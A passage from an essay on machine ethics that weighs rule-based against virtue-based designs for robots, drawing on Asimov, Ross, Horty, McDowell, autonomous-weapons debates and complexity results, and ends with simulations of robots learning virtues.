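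That is a good answer for most nights, since a robot that can ask does not need much wisdom of its own. It works less well in the case Scheutz and Arnold chose, where the physician is away and has authorised neither the robot nor the nurse to give the drug. The robot then has to rely on a priority or a number set earlier by someone who may never have imagined this situation. The virtue ethicist is right that explicit norms still require judgement, but it doesn't follow that the robot needs a character, or that a trained network would judge any better. If the robot does open the cabinet, the physician can find out when she returns which norm it broke and what it put ahead of her consent, and she can change that priority before the next night shift.

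## Are rules too simple?

People who doubt that rules can make a robot ethical often say that morality is too complicated for rules. This complaint covers four separate problems. Rules can conflict, they can have exceptions that nobody listed, and they can contain words, such as "harm" or "combatant", that take judgement to apply. A robot can also follow its rules perfectly and still cause terrible results. A reply that addresses one of these problems may not address the others.

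### When rules conflict

Discussions usually start with the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. They require a robot (1) not to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm, (2) to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law, and (3) to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two. The ranking settles some conflicts. For example, a robot ordered to hurt someone must refuse. But as Lin and colleagues point out, Asimov's robots still reach deadlock when two people give them contradictory orders, or when protecting one person might harm another. In both cases the conflict arises within a single law, so ranking the laws doesn't help.

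In *Virtue Ethics for Robots*, Hicks (2014) discusses two harder cases. In one, a military robot finds an enemy squad barricaded in a building with a dozen children. If it attacks, it may kill the children, and if it holds back, the squad may escape and do harm later. In the other, a driverless car on a narrow street cannot brake in time for a child who has run into the road, and if it swerves into the parked cars, it may kill its passenger. Hicks thinks every available option in these cases is seriously wrong in some respect. A theory with only one fundamental principle cannot easily account for this, because the principle would have to imply both that the robot should act and that it should not.

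Theories with several principles do better. The best known is that of the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who developed the idea of prima facie duties. Ross thought that people can know their basic duties, such as not harming others, but can have only "probable opinion" about which one prevails when they conflict. A program needs a more definite answer. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson tried to derive one from examples, in a program called W.D. and a later one called GenEth. People score how far each option in a case satisfies or violates each duty and tell the program which option is right. The program then searches for a rule that fits all the verdicts.

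In the Andersons' best-known medical example, a patient refuses treatment, and a carer must either accept the refusal or try again to persuade the patient. Their program inferred that the carer should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve any harm or a severe loss of benefit. This rule is easy to read, and it settles the conflict without always ranking one duty above another.

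Graff (2024), a philosopher at Utrecht, objects that humans make most of the ethical judgments in such systems, because somebody has to score the duties first. Suppose a care-home resident refuses her tablets because her son has frightened her about them. The hard part is noticing that her choice is not fully her own. Once a nurse has noticed and lowered the score for autonomy, applying the rule is trivial. *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* adds that priorities learned from ordinary people may include their prejudices. The Andersons' method is still a good answer to the objection that rules conflict, but it doesn't answer the other objections.

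Hicks also complains that approaches based on principles usually start from a fixed list of options. The military robot might drive everyone out of the building with smoke, or call for support. The criticism is fair for a program that only scores the options it is given, but less fair for rule-based robots in general, since Scheutz's control software already looks for a new plan when its first one breaks a rule.

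### Exceptions nobody listed

A rule can also give the wrong answer when no other rule opposes it. The standard remedy is to make rules defeasible, so that each one holds unless a stronger consideration overrides it. The philosopher John Horty, whose logic of agents Bringsjord's group used, worked out a formal version. As *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) explains, Horty's theory has three parts:

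⟨W, D, <⟩

W is a set of facts. D is a set of default rules of the form X → Y, which means that X is a reason to do Y. δ < δ′ means that rule δ′ has priority over rule δ. A rule becomes active when its premise is true. Roughly, it then binds the agent unless a higher-priority active rule requires something incompatible.

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, build a whole design around such rules. In GRACE, a moral module works out which kinds of action are permissible, the AI agent chooses among them, and a guard blocks anything else. Their example is an imagined AI therapist that starts with two rules:

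- δ₁: X is sensitive information → protect X
- δ₂: the patient wishes for X → follow the wish

The second has priority (δ₁ < δ₂). A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is sensitive, so δ₁ applies, and nothing outranks it. The therapist therefore keeps the location to itself and does nothing. A moral adviser, who might be a human overseer or a committee of experts, objects that it should have reported the danger. The system then adds a rule:

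- δ₃: harm is foreseeable → report the risk

This exception has priority over δ₁. The privacy rule remains in force for every other patient, and anyone can see what overrides it. That makes the system easier to correct than one long rule whose exceptions are hard to find. But the exception was added only after the therapist had left a patient in danger. Jahn and colleagues think nobody could write a complete set of rules for therapy, so they include the adviser.

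They then make the case harder by having the patient add "please do not intervene in my plan!" Now δ₂ supports respecting his wish and δ₃ supports reporting the risk, and neither outranks the other. The moral module passes both options to the AI agent, which may decide by estimating how great the risk is and whether an intervention would succeed. So the rules leave the hardest decision in the example to the agent they were supposed to govern.

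A designer could give δ₃ priority over δ₂, but the therapist would then also report a competent adult who had asked it not to tell her family about a dangerous climb. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a more flexible version of Horty's theory, in which the ranking depends on reasons. The patient's state of mind could then determine whether his wish or the danger takes priority, though somebody would still have to supply that reason. Asimov's deadlock can also still occur within a single rule, because GRACE does not rank two applications of the same rule. If one patient had two incompatible wishes, the AI agent would again have to choose between them.

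### Words that need judgement

Lin and colleagues ask how a robot that follows Asimov's First Law would know that a surgeon holding a knife over a wounded soldier is not about to harm him. The robot's difficulty is telling whether the law applies, not making an exception to it or resolving a conflict with another rule. Philosophers of law call words such as "harm" open-textured, because no definition settles every future case. If engineers define harm as cutting someone without a medical purpose, the robot still has to recognise medical purposes.

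Graff gives an example closer to the care home. An elderly patient refuses his medicine, and a robot must decide whether to alert his family. That depends partly on whether he can make rational decisions and whether his relatives are overbearing. Engineers could tell the robot to alert the relatives only if they are "appropriately concerned". But relatives show concern through their tone of voice, how often they visit and countless other things, and Graff doubts that any finite set of rules covers them all.

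One reply, proposed by Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) in *Taking Principles Seriously*, is to write the ethical principles in logic and use machine learning only to judge whether the relevant facts hold. They point out that a rule-based ethics need not treat every case alike, because its rules can take the form "If the facts are such-and-such, then do A". This is promising for the surgeon, since a trained vision system might well recognise an operation, but less so for the family, because whether their concern is appropriate is partly a moral question. The same difficulty affects Kim and colleagues' own example of a moral rule, that it is wrong to "gratuitously lie to someone", since no camera or microphone can detect that a lie is gratuitous.

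The virtue ethicist Rosalind Hursthouse made a different reply, though she was defending virtue ethics rather than rules. In *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), she answered critics who said that virtue ethics gives people no guidance about what to do. She argued that every virtue yields an instruction, such as "do what is honest", and every vice a prohibition. People need judgement to know what is honest, but she replied that deontologists' rules also contain words that take judgement to apply. If she is right, virtue ethicists can't dismiss rules as mechanical, a move that *Virtues and rules* describes as one of the best-known rhetorical tropes in contemporary philosophy. But her point doesn't help engineers much, because "be honest" is as hard to program as "do no harm".

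### Obeying the rules with terrible results

Asimov's stories also show that repairing a rule can create a new loophole. A robot that obeys the First Law could hand someone a glass of contaminated water if it did not know about the contamination. Asimov therefore rewrote the law to forbid only what the robot knows to be harmful. But a criminal could then divide a murder among several robots. One places the dynamite, another attaches a cord and a third lights it, and none of them knows that it is helping to kill anyone.

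The clause about inaction also causes problems. A robot that must prevent all harm might spend all its time reducing small risks and never do its job. But if engineers delete the clause, a robot could start an automatic firing sequence, see a civilian wander into the line of fire, and let the sequence continue.

In the dynamite case, each robot does something harmless by its own standards, and the harm comes from their combined actions. Adding an exception to any one robot's rules would not obviously prevent it. The better remedy is to have somebody supervise the robots as a group.

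A real example comes from the Netherlands, though most of those following the rules were people rather than machines. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered them to repay the money. Most had made innocent administrative mistakes. Graff cites several politicians and journalists who concluded that officials had relied on general checklists and algorithms and had too little freedom to consider individual cases. The scandal had other causes too, but it suggests that putting a human in the process is not enough if the human has to follow the same checklist.

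The obvious reply is to add a rule about outcomes. Asimov later added a "Zeroth Law" against harming humanity, which outranks the other three. A robot could then kill one person to save the species, if it could tell that the species was in danger. A utilitarian robot would go further and judge every action by its outcome. This would take a great deal of computation, and the robot might have an innocent person executed to prevent a deadly riot. Many people would think that as bad as anything a rigid rule could produce.

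A more modest reply is that the robot only has to do better than people, a standard Lin and colleagues share with Arkin. By this standard, one terrible result does not show that the rules are inadequate. Critics would have to show that rule-following robots produce more such results than the people they replace.

### McDowell's case against a moral code

The philosophical version of the objection comes from McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*. It is more ambitious than any of the four complaints, because it is meant to apply to every possible code. The argument runs roughly as follows:

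1. A virtuous person reliably recognises what a situation requires.
2. If rules could capture this knowledge, anyone could reach the right verdicts by applying them mechanically.
3. However carefully somebody drew up the rules, there would be cases in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong".
4. So no set of rules captures what the virtuous person knows.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. McDowell supports it with Aristotle's remark that the best generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. Graff adds support from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who argues that a rule has to mention features that can recur, but what we owe a friend may depend on a history that belongs to that friendship alone.

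McDowell also had to explain how a virtuous person could be consistent without following a code. He drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who observed that any finite set of examples can be continued in many ways. Even an explicit rule needs interpreting, and a second rule for interpreting the first would need interpreting too. People agree on how to continue because they share what Wittgenstein called a form of life, which includes interests, feelings and a sense of which things are similar. If arithmetic depends on this shared form of life, the lack of a code is no reason to think moral judgement irrational.

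McDowell rejects the idea that hard cases are hard only because we are not clever enough to apply our principles. A defender of rules might argue this, and *Virtue and reason III* (2019), a set of teaching notes on McDowell, presents it as a consequence of thinking that moral reasoning is deduction. McDowell says that when we run out of arguments about a hard case, we may be able to appeal only to the other person's ability to see it as we do.

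This argument is plausible, but the failure of every code so far does not prove that all future codes will fail. The argument also leaves open how often a good code would go wrong. A robot whose rules gave the wrong answer once in a million cases would lack what McDowell's virtuous person knows, but a hospital might still find it useful.

### From virtue to autonomous weapons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, turned this into an argument against weapons that choose their own targets. They wanted an objection that better technology could not remove. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2015) sets out its core in three lines:

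1. Autonomous weapons can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement.

Purves and colleagues focus mostly on the second premise, and they draw on more than virtue ethics to support it. They quote the utilitarian John Stuart Mill, who thought that any rules of conduct would need exceptions, and they note that Ross and many Kantians also leave a large role for judgement. The premise is fairly strong if it means only that people need judgement to apply moral principles.

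The first premise is the weak one. Purves and colleagues say that any artificial intelligence must come from "a discrete list of instructions provided by humans". In a sense this is true of a neural network, since a computer runs it by following instructions, but those instructions concern how to multiply signals and adjust weights, and need not contain any moral principles. The fact that a machine runs on instructions therefore does not show that somebody must have written morality into them. Philosophical Disquisitions makes a similar objection and names two ways round the premise, machine learning and copying a human brain in a computer. A network's lack of a moral code does not settle whether it can learn good moral judgement.

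The argument works better against Arkin's robot, whose constraints really are a list. But Arkin could accept the conclusion, because he promised only that the robot would obey the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do. To argue against his robot, Purves and colleagues need another premise, that whoever decides to kill in war must be able to exercise moral judgement. In a second objection, they defend this premise by imagining a sociopath who obeys the laws of war perfectly but gives no weight to moral reasons. They think we would be uneasy about sending him to fight, and that we should be uneasy about the robot for the same reason.

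They allow that other considerations could outweigh this one, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes. Philosophical Disquisitions imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5% of the time. These figures are invented, but if real ones were close, the soldier's better reasons would be little comfort to the people he hit by mistake.

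### Tasks that rules can handle

The remaining reply is to give rule-based robots only suitable work. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* (*AI & Society*, 2023) makes this reply to an objection, based on the work of the philosopher Julia Annas, that top-down design treats ethics like a technical manual, which anyone can follow without understanding. The paper concedes that a machine designed this way could not be trusted with decisions where many considerations compete, such as which patient a doctor should treat first. But where the right answers are fairly uncontroversial, it argues that top-down design is better because people can predict what the machine will do and examine how it decided.

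The paper also considers the possibility that a manual could do measurably better than doctors in tests, but doubts that we should take it seriously. It says that such a result would show that the doctors were incompetent, not that the manual was reliable. This seems hasty, because if the manual kept outperforming the doctors, patients would have good reason to prefer it, whatever that implied about the doctors.

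Graff, who is much less sympathetic to rules, reaches a similar compromise. He thinks rules can work where designers can list nearly all the features that might matter and state exactly how each one matters. He suggests looking for decisions that officials make on the public's behalf and in which we don't want them to use their own discretion. His example is disaster triage, in which medical staff share out scarce resources among too many patients. Most countries already use checklists or decision trees for this, partly because people want the choice to be impersonal. Graff and the 2023 paper agree on the principle but differ over whether choosing between patients is a suitable task for rules. The answer probably depends on whether a disaster plan has already set the priorities.

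Existing law is the other natural source of rules, and Arkin started there. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, goes further and argues that the values behind the rule of law require its automation. But a machine cannot necessarily apply a law that legislators have written down. Schieman, in *LAWS and the Law*, warns that even modest compliance with the laws of war is demanding, because the rules differ in kind, their words vary in meaning, and applying them can require reasoning about the whole situation. Lin and colleagues note that military codes cannot anticipate everything either, and leave many choices to the soldier's best judgement. Using existing law spares engineers the job of choosing the rules, but does little to help a machine with cases like the surgeon with the knife.

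How far the objection succeeds therefore depends on how open the robot's task is. It also depends on whether the robot has a safe default, such as refusing to act and calling a person:

| | Refusing to act is safe | Refusing to act is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Designers can list what matters** | Cash machine: rules are enough | Disaster triage with agreed priorities: rules are enough if they cover every patient |
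| **Designers cannot list what matters** | Checking benefit claims: rules can pick out cases for an official with real discretion | Therapist with a suicidal patient: rules alone are not enough |

Arkin's robots belong mostly on the left because they can hold their fire, although holding fire is not safe when other soldiers depend on them for protection. The driverless car belongs at the bottom right. Braking is usually a good default, but in the case Hicks chose, the car cannot brake in time.

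A safe default also works only if the robot detects that it needs one. A program can stop when it detects a contradiction between two rules or when its sensors report low certainty. An exception that nobody listed triggers no such warning, because the rule seems to apply. A robot that classifies the surgeon as an attacker with high certainty won't pause to ask anyone. For open tasks, then, the ability to refuse is not enough, and people also have to check some of the decisions that the robot made with high certainty.

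## Are rules too hard to compute?

A code with the right answer to every case would be no use to a robot that could not work out the answer in time. Lin and colleagues think this problem affects both duty-based and utilitarian robots. Either kind of robot needs to know the relevant effects of its actions and how the people around it think, and has to judge whether it has enough information to begin. In their report to the Navy, they call the resulting computational load "impossible", and a utilitarian robot might still be calculating when it needed to act. They blame a version of the frame problem, as Wallach had in his lecture the year before.

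### The frame problem

The frame problem is the difficulty of working out which facts and effects are relevant to an action without considering all of them. Suppose a care robot has to move a resident's wheelchair that is blocking the medicine cabinet. The resident's call button is clipped to the armrest, so moving the chair would pull the cord out of the wall, but it wouldn't change the time of her next dose or the colour of the curtains. A nurse would see that the cord matters without ever thinking about the curtains.

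A program could check 1,000 facts about the ward one by one in an instant. But the cord matters mainly because this resident's voice is too weak to call for help, so the program must also consider facts in combination. One thousand facts form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million sets of three. A robot that examined every set to rule out the irrelevant ones would save no work.

Rules don't remove the problem. A robot that follows the rule "Do not endanger residents" will know to leave the chair alone only if it has noticed the cord. A utilitarian robot has a harder task, since any effect on anyone's well-being could count, but both robots need to know what moving the chair will do.

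### From checking rules to searching for plans

Checking a fixed list of rules takes little computation once the robot has the relevant facts. Suppose a robot has 20 prohibitions like those in Arkin's governor, each with three conditions joined by "and", and its sensors have already marked every condition true or false. The robot reads 60 values, performs 40 operations to combine them within the rules, and performs 19 more to find out whether any rule forbids the action, for a total of 119 steps. With 10,000 such rules it would need 59,999 steps, which an ordinary processor can do in well under a millisecond.

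Perception and planning take more computation than checking a rule. The robot's vision system has to turn millions of pixels into "the resident is in pain" before any rule can apply. If the robot must also find a plan, the number of possibilities grows very fast with each added step. Ten options at each of ten steps give ten billion sequences. A computer that evaluated a million sequences a second would take almost three hours to evaluate them all, and about three million years if the plan had twenty steps.

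The robot can't avoid this by scoring each action separately, because an action's value can depend on which others it is combined with. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, gives the example of a salad bar, where sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious but revolting together. Medicines can interact in the same way. Four possible actions, each used at most once, give 15 combinations, or 64 if the order matters. Ten actions give 1,023, or 9,864,100 if the order matters.

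Kant's test, whether everyone could act on the same intention, also involves other people. Stenseke calculates how much computation a simpler, related rule requires, the Golden Rule. A robot that treats others as it would want to be treated compares each of n actions with each of p stored preferences. This takes np comparisons, so two actions and five preferences need only ten. But this version of the rule would stop a judge from sending anyone to prison, because the judge would not want to be imprisoned.

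If the robot uses the preferences of o other people instead, it makes npo comparisons, which comes to 600 for a care home of 60 people and 80 billion for a world of eight billion. A fast computer can manage even the larger number, but nobody has a list of what eight billion people prefer, or even a reliable one for the care home. The computation needed for Kant's own test is harder to estimate, because the robot would have to work out what would happen if a whole community adopted the rule.

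### A robot at the edge of a hole

In 2014 the roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu tested a robot with what they called a consequence engine, a simulator that predicted the results of each possible next move. Built-in rules then selected the move that led to the least harm. In the test, other small robots stood in for people and rolled towards a hole in the floor.

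When one of these robots was in danger, the rescuer headed it off. When two approached the hole at once, it saved neither in 14 of 33 trials. In the other 19, it usually saved one and occasionally both.

The robot failed because nothing made it keep to its earlier choice, not because it had too much to calculate. The engine evaluated only next moves, not long sequences, and produced its predictions in time, but it then kept producing new ones. When the robot set off towards one of the two robots in danger, the other's danger could become more pressing, so it turned round and lost the time it needed to save either. The delivery robot in the corridor, in Arnold and colleagues' example, similarly kept no record of where it had come from. A rule to finish a rescue once begun would take almost no computation.

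In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), Winfield accepts a philosopher's description of his robot as consequentialist. He thinks consequentialism suits engineers because a simulator can estimate consequences, and he finds it much harder to see how to build a robot with deontological or virtue ethics. He also calls his robot an "ethical zombie" because it can only follow its harm-minimising rules and cannot justify its decisions afterwards. Its designers avoided most of the frame problem by deciding in advance what counted as harm, but a robot in a care home would need a longer list of harms.

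### What the formal results say

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how fast the work grows with the size of the input, n. Stenseke applies their categories to ethics:

| Term | Meaning | Moral example |
|---|---|---|
| Tractable | The number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² | Checking whether a plan contains a forbidden act |
| NP-hard | At least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly; most experts believe no fast method works in all cases | Calculating the exact probability of harm in an arbitrary network of causes |
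| PSPACE-complete | Among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a tractable amount of memory, however long it takes; probably harder than checking problems | Deciding whether a plan leads to the best outcome within reach |
| Undecidable | No program gives the right answer in every case, whatever its time and memory | Finding the best policy for an unlimited future when the robot sees only part of its surroundings |

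In 2005, Reynolds found that evaluating actions by either main theory, consequentialism or deontology, takes exponential time in the worst case, as Stenseke and Balkenius report in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*. Exponential growth means that each addition to the problem multiplies the work, as each extra step did in the planning example.

Later work considered the theories separately. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) define several tests that a finished plan might have to pass. Their deontological test gives every act a moral value and requires that none be negative, so a plan of ten acts needs ten look-ups. Their do-no-harm test requires that any harm at the end would still have occurred whichever acts the robot left out. Ten acts give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions of the plan, counting the full one and the empty one. The utilitarian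 test requires that no reachable state be better than the one the plan leads to. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe the ward, there may be more than a billion states to compare.

The formal results follow the same order. The deontological test takes time proportional to the length of the plan, while the utilitarian test is PSPACE-complete. The do-no-harm test is co-NP-complete. A computer can quickly confirm that a plan fails if it is given one shortened version that avoids the harm, but confirming that a plan passes may require ruling out every shortened version.

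But the deontological test takes little computation because the modellers assign each action a moral value in advance, so the program doesn't have to work it out. Lindner and colleagues try the test on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can pull a lever to divert it on to a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. The test permits pulling and forbids pushing because the modellers gave pulling a value of 0 and pushing a value of −1, values many people would agree with.

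This may also explain how Reynolds's result and the later ones can both be right, since "deontology" can mean either looking up labels that somebody else supplied or working out what duty requires. Stenseke thinks it may be misleading to rank the theories by how much computation they require, because that depends on which version of each theory the machine has to carry out.

Rules also require a lot of computation when the robot has to find a plan that obeys them. According to *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022), one version of this problem is PSPACE-complete: deciding whether any plan satisfies all of a robot's moral requirements. Scheutz's control software has to run a search of this general kind whenever it needs a new plan.

 

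Proofs can also take a lot of computation. Checking 20 rules against one known situation took 119 steps, but engineers may also want to know whether there is any situation in which the robot could obey them all. With 30 yes-or-no facts, there are again more than a billion situations to try. This is the satisfiability problem, the first problem proved to be NP-complete (NP-hard, but with solutions that a computer can check quickly). In first-order logic, no program can decide for every formula whether it is valid. Stenseke reports a similar result for part of the logic of agency behind Horty's "ought to see to it that", which Bringsjord's group used for its hospital robots. Engineers can make proofs faster by using a less expressive logic. One deontic logic in the survey is tractable, but it can apply obligation and permission only to simple statements and their negations.

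### Does the halting problem rule out moral machines?

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, argues from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what it predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it will run forever. The checker would then be wrong about that program, which contradicts the assumption that it works for every program.

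Passamonti applies this to a military drone that has learned from data that it should destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. The drone has locked on to an airbase when civilians gather beside the target, apparently as human shields, and it must decide whether to abort. If its calculation never ends, it will strike without having decided to. Turing's theorem means that no "Moral Checking Machine" can tell in advance, for every such case, whether the drone will reach a decision. Passamonti concludes that the drone isn't a moral agent, because a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances.

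The theorem doesn't support this conclusion. It rules out a single checker that works for every program, but engineers can still prove that a particular program stops. The program that checked 20 rules always stops after 119 steps. A typical trained network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so engineers can count its operations beforehand too. If a more complicated system might take too long, they can add a timer that aborts the attack after two seconds without an answer. The drone in the example is dangerous because of a design fault, which is that it keeps attacking by default. Arkin's governor avoids this fault by blocking attacks by default.

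A timer guarantees that the drone will do something, but not that it will do the right thing. Passamonti's argument, though, was about whether a decision is certain to be reached. He says a human operator would always decide, but people sometimes freeze, so they don't meet that standard either. He directs the argument at machines that learn their principles and leaves open how far it applies to machines with programmed rules. If the argument worked, it would count against learned virtue more directly than against Arkin.

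Stenseke mentions a broader result, Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can determine for every other program whether it will behave in a given way, such as never giving an unauthorised dose. The same reply applies, because the care home needs to verify only one robot, and its engineers can choose a design that makes verification possible, as Arnold and Scheutz recommend.

### How good does the answer have to be?

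Stenseke concludes from these results that perfect moral machines are impossible. That seems right, but few people in this debate were asking for them. Arkin, like Lin and colleagues, wanted robots that did better than people, who also have limited time and knowledge. Lin and colleagues raise an objection of this kind themselves, and reply that humans get by with rough rules and a robot might do the same. One model that psychologists fitted to data from many games suggests that people think, on average, only about one and a half levels deep about what others expect them to do.

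Utilitarians also reply that Bentham, Mill and Henry Sidgwick offered their principle as a standard for judging acts, not as a calculation to perform before each one. Stenseke's Moral Tractability Thesis holds, in part, that if a theory is supposed to guide an agent, following it should be feasible with the agent's resources.

Limited computing resources can even help players cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by cheating, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both cheat. If perfectly rational players know how many rounds they will play, they cheat from the start. They have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Stenseke cites a 1985 proof that players can sustain cooperation if their memories are too small to count the rounds.

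Still, having the same limits as people doesn't mean performing as well as they do. A robot with as much computing power as a nurse, but without the nurse's lifetime of knowledge about cords, chairs and weak voices, could pull the call button out of the wall.

Approximate answers only partly solve the problem. For some problems, including calculating probabilities in arbitrary networks of causes, even finding an answer guaranteed to be close is NP-hard. The guarantee may also be too weak, since an approximation might achieve only half the value of the best option. Half the possible pain relief may be acceptable for an hour, but evacuating only half the residents from a fire is not, so someone has to decide case by case how good an approximation must be.

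The better reply is that these results describe the worst cases. Suppose 20 yes-or-no events form a chain, in which each depends only on the one before. The events have 2²⁰, or just over a million, possible combinations, but a program can find the probability of the last event in about 80 steps by working along the chain. Many practical problems have some structure like this. However, engineers may simplify the network until it is easy to solve and leave out the connection that matters, such as the one between the chair and the call button.

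### Does virtue avoid the cost?

A robot with good habits might respond at once, without searching. Stenseke and Balkenius show how much computation stored answers can save, using a simulation of ten situations in which each action had a fixed value between −40 and +40 that was not given to the programs in advance. One program tried every action and then compared all the results again whenever a situation recurred. Another accepted any action with a positive result, which was faster but gave worse outcomes. A third tried every action and then stored the best one as a rule. It did as well as the first with a twentieth of the computation.

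The authors call the stored answer a deontological rule, but it could equally represent a habit. The program still had to try the bad actions first. Trying them does no harm in a simulation, but a care robot can't try every dose to find the best one.

Learning from other people's examples is safer, and there is a formula for how many examples are enough. It comes from a theory of learning that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984:

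n = (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ)

Here ε is the error rate the trainers will accept, δ is the risk they will accept of training not achieving that rate, and |H| is the number of candidate habits the learner considers. The formula assumes that one of the candidates is right and that the examples are typical of the cases the robot will meet.

Suppose 20 yes-or-no features describe each request for medicine, such as whether the resident is in pain and whether the physician has consented. The robot should approve only requests that match one pattern, in which each feature must be present, must be absent or doesn't matter. There are 3²⁰ possible patterns, about 3.5 billion. With ε and δ both at 0.05, about 500 examples are enough. Lowering the allowed error rate, ε, to one in a thousand raises the number of examples to about 25,000.

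With no restriction on the form of the habit, the learner has to consider every way of sorting the situations into yes and no. By the formula, it then needs about 14.5 million examples, although there are only about a million different situations. Training is feasible only because the designers have narrowed the set of possible habits, partly by deciding which 20 features might matter. They have dealt with some of the frame problem for the robot, as people who write rulebooks do.

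Finding the best habit can also be hard. For a one-layer network, like the one that learned to favour plain answers, finding the weights that make the fewest mistakes is NP-hard in general if some of the examples are wrong. In practice, large networks learn far better than such results suggest, and Stenseke notes that researchers have no rigorous explanation for this. Worst-case results are therefore a poor guide to how hard learning is in practice, as they are for rules.

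Training and rule-writing both happen beforehand, when no resident is waiting. Stenseke points out that laws are easy to follow largely because courts and other institutions have done the hard work of interpreting them. The care robot can likewise check its consent rule quickly because physicians and lawyers have already spent years thinking about consent. The amount of computation required is a good reason not to make a robot work out its ethics from scratch at the bedside, but it doesn't favour habits over rules.

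## Can a robot learn virtue from experience?

Wallach and Allen thought practice could supply the details a description of honesty leaves out, but they offered no working example. Other researchers have since built several small ones. Each time, someone had to decide what would count as a virtue and what feedback the machine would learn from. In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) list three possible sources of feedback: other people's reactions, the machine's own review of what it did, and the example of people who behave well. A care robot could learn from a resident's complaint, from checking its reply against a description of honesty, or from watching a good nurse.

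### Networks that sort moral cases

Marcello Guarini trained neural networks to classify actions as permissible or impermissible without giving them any explicit principles. In 2017 Don Howard and Ioan Muntean built a more ambitious proposal on this work. They treated a virtue as a disposition of a network and wanted to produce virtues by simulated evolution. The evolution would vary the networks' weights, their learning rules and the connections between their units.

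In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, Stenseke (2022) objects that this search has infinitely many dimensions. Howard and Muntean also left unclear how the computer would score a network's moral fitness, so Stenseke thinks even unlimited computing power would not guarantee a good result. They published only fragmentary results, from an experiment in which networks learned to spot anomalies in moral data, which is far from acting well.

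### Courage on a simulated island

Stenseke's own system does act, though only in a simulation. It is based on the tragedy of the commons, in which people who each pursue their own interest leave everyone worse off. One hundred agents live on a central island and cross a bridge each day to one of four other islands, only one of which has food. An agent that finds the food gains 1.25 units of energy, and every agent uses 1 unit a day. An agent that knows where the food is has a net gain of 0.25 units a day, while one that guesses loses about 0.69 on average. Agents also have a 10% chance of falling into the water on the way out. They can ask each other where the food is, call for help and beg.

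Each agent has three virtues (courage, generosity and honesty), each a number from −1 to +1. Following Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between two extremes, Stenseke places courage between cowardice at −1 and recklessness at +1. The strength of the current also varies from −1 to +1, and an agent attempts a rescue only if its courage is greater than the current. A stronger current makes failure more likely, and if the rescue fails, both agents drown.

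These numbers explain why the middle is best. Suppose that every strength of current is equally likely and only one agent is close enough to help:

| Courage of the possible rescuer | When it attempts a rescue | Average deaths per fall |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Never | 1 |
| 0 | In the weaker half of currents | 0.75 |
| +1 | Always | 1 |

A reckless agent costs as many lives as a cowardly one.

The agents start with random virtues and learn from what happens when they respond to one another. If an agent gives food to a beggar and the result counts as good, its generosity changes by 0.1 to make giving more likely. Stenseke tried three definitions of a good result. The selfish one penalizes agents for sharing food or attempting a rescue. The social one depends on praise and blame from other agents, who approve of honesty, rescues and sharing. The third combines selfish and selfless rewards.

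In some runs the agents could also copy a moral exemplar, meaning another agent that has the same kind of reward and has earned more of it. The simulation replaces agents that die, usually with a blend of two others, so the population can change even without learning. Stenseke ran each version ten times for 1,000 simulated days, and measured deaths on a scale where lower is better:

| Reward | Death rate | Death rate when agents copy exemplars |
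|---|---|---|
| None (no learning) | 2.45 | Not tested |
| Selfish | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise and blame | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| Selfish and selfless combined | 1.84 | 1.80 |

With the combined reward, the death rate was 25% lower than with no learning. Praise and blame helped much less because they encouraged agents to attempt hopeless rescues and give away food they needed. The selfish agents learned to let each other drown, even though they had the same three virtues and the same learning method as the others.

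This is good evidence that a machine can learn a useful balance from experience when somebody has given it a suitable reward. But the simulation leaves out the hardest part of the care robot's job. Each situation on the island involves only one virtue, so honesty never conflicts with kindness the way it did when the resident asked about her evening tablet.

### What would it cost to bribe the robot?

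In *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents*, Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues (2022) propose training machines on role-playing games. They chose *Papers, Please*, in which the player is an immigration officer who checks documents and has a family to feed. Some travellers offer bribes, and some are spies whose admission has no effect until much later. The moral stakes come from many small decisions. Vishwanath and colleagues think this is closer to how people develop character than a single dramatic dilemma is.

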